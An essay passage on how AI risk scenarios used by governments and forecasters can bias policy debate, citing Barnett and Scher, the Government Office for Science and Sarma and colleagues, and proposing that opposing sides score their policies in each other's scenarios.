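Whoever writes the scenarios also decides what the argument is about. Barnett and Scher gave their preferred scenario the lowest or joint lowest rating for every risk. They openly favour it, and they may be right, but a reader who accepts their four futures has already accepted most of their case. The Government Office for Science has no favourite, but it wants its scenarios to be a "shared baseline" across government. That makes departments' plans easier to compare, but any omission in the scenarios affects them all. Central banks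 had this problem when many relied on the same faulty estimate of climate damage.

AI forecasters form a small community. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. Their own report raises a similar concern, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft. The researchers disclosed this, checked every citation and saw no consistent slant, but they acknowledge that the models might share blind spots.

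Governments could reduce this influence by commissioning two sets of scenarios from people who disagree, and having each side score its preferred policy in the other's scenarios. Barnett and Scher would have to say how a halt fares if AI levels off in 2028 and hospitals have gone without useful tools, while Narayanan and Kapoor would have to say how their approach fares if AI research speeds up tenfold inside one company before anyone outside notices. Barnett and Scher have already invited corrections from people whose scenarios they may have misdescribed.
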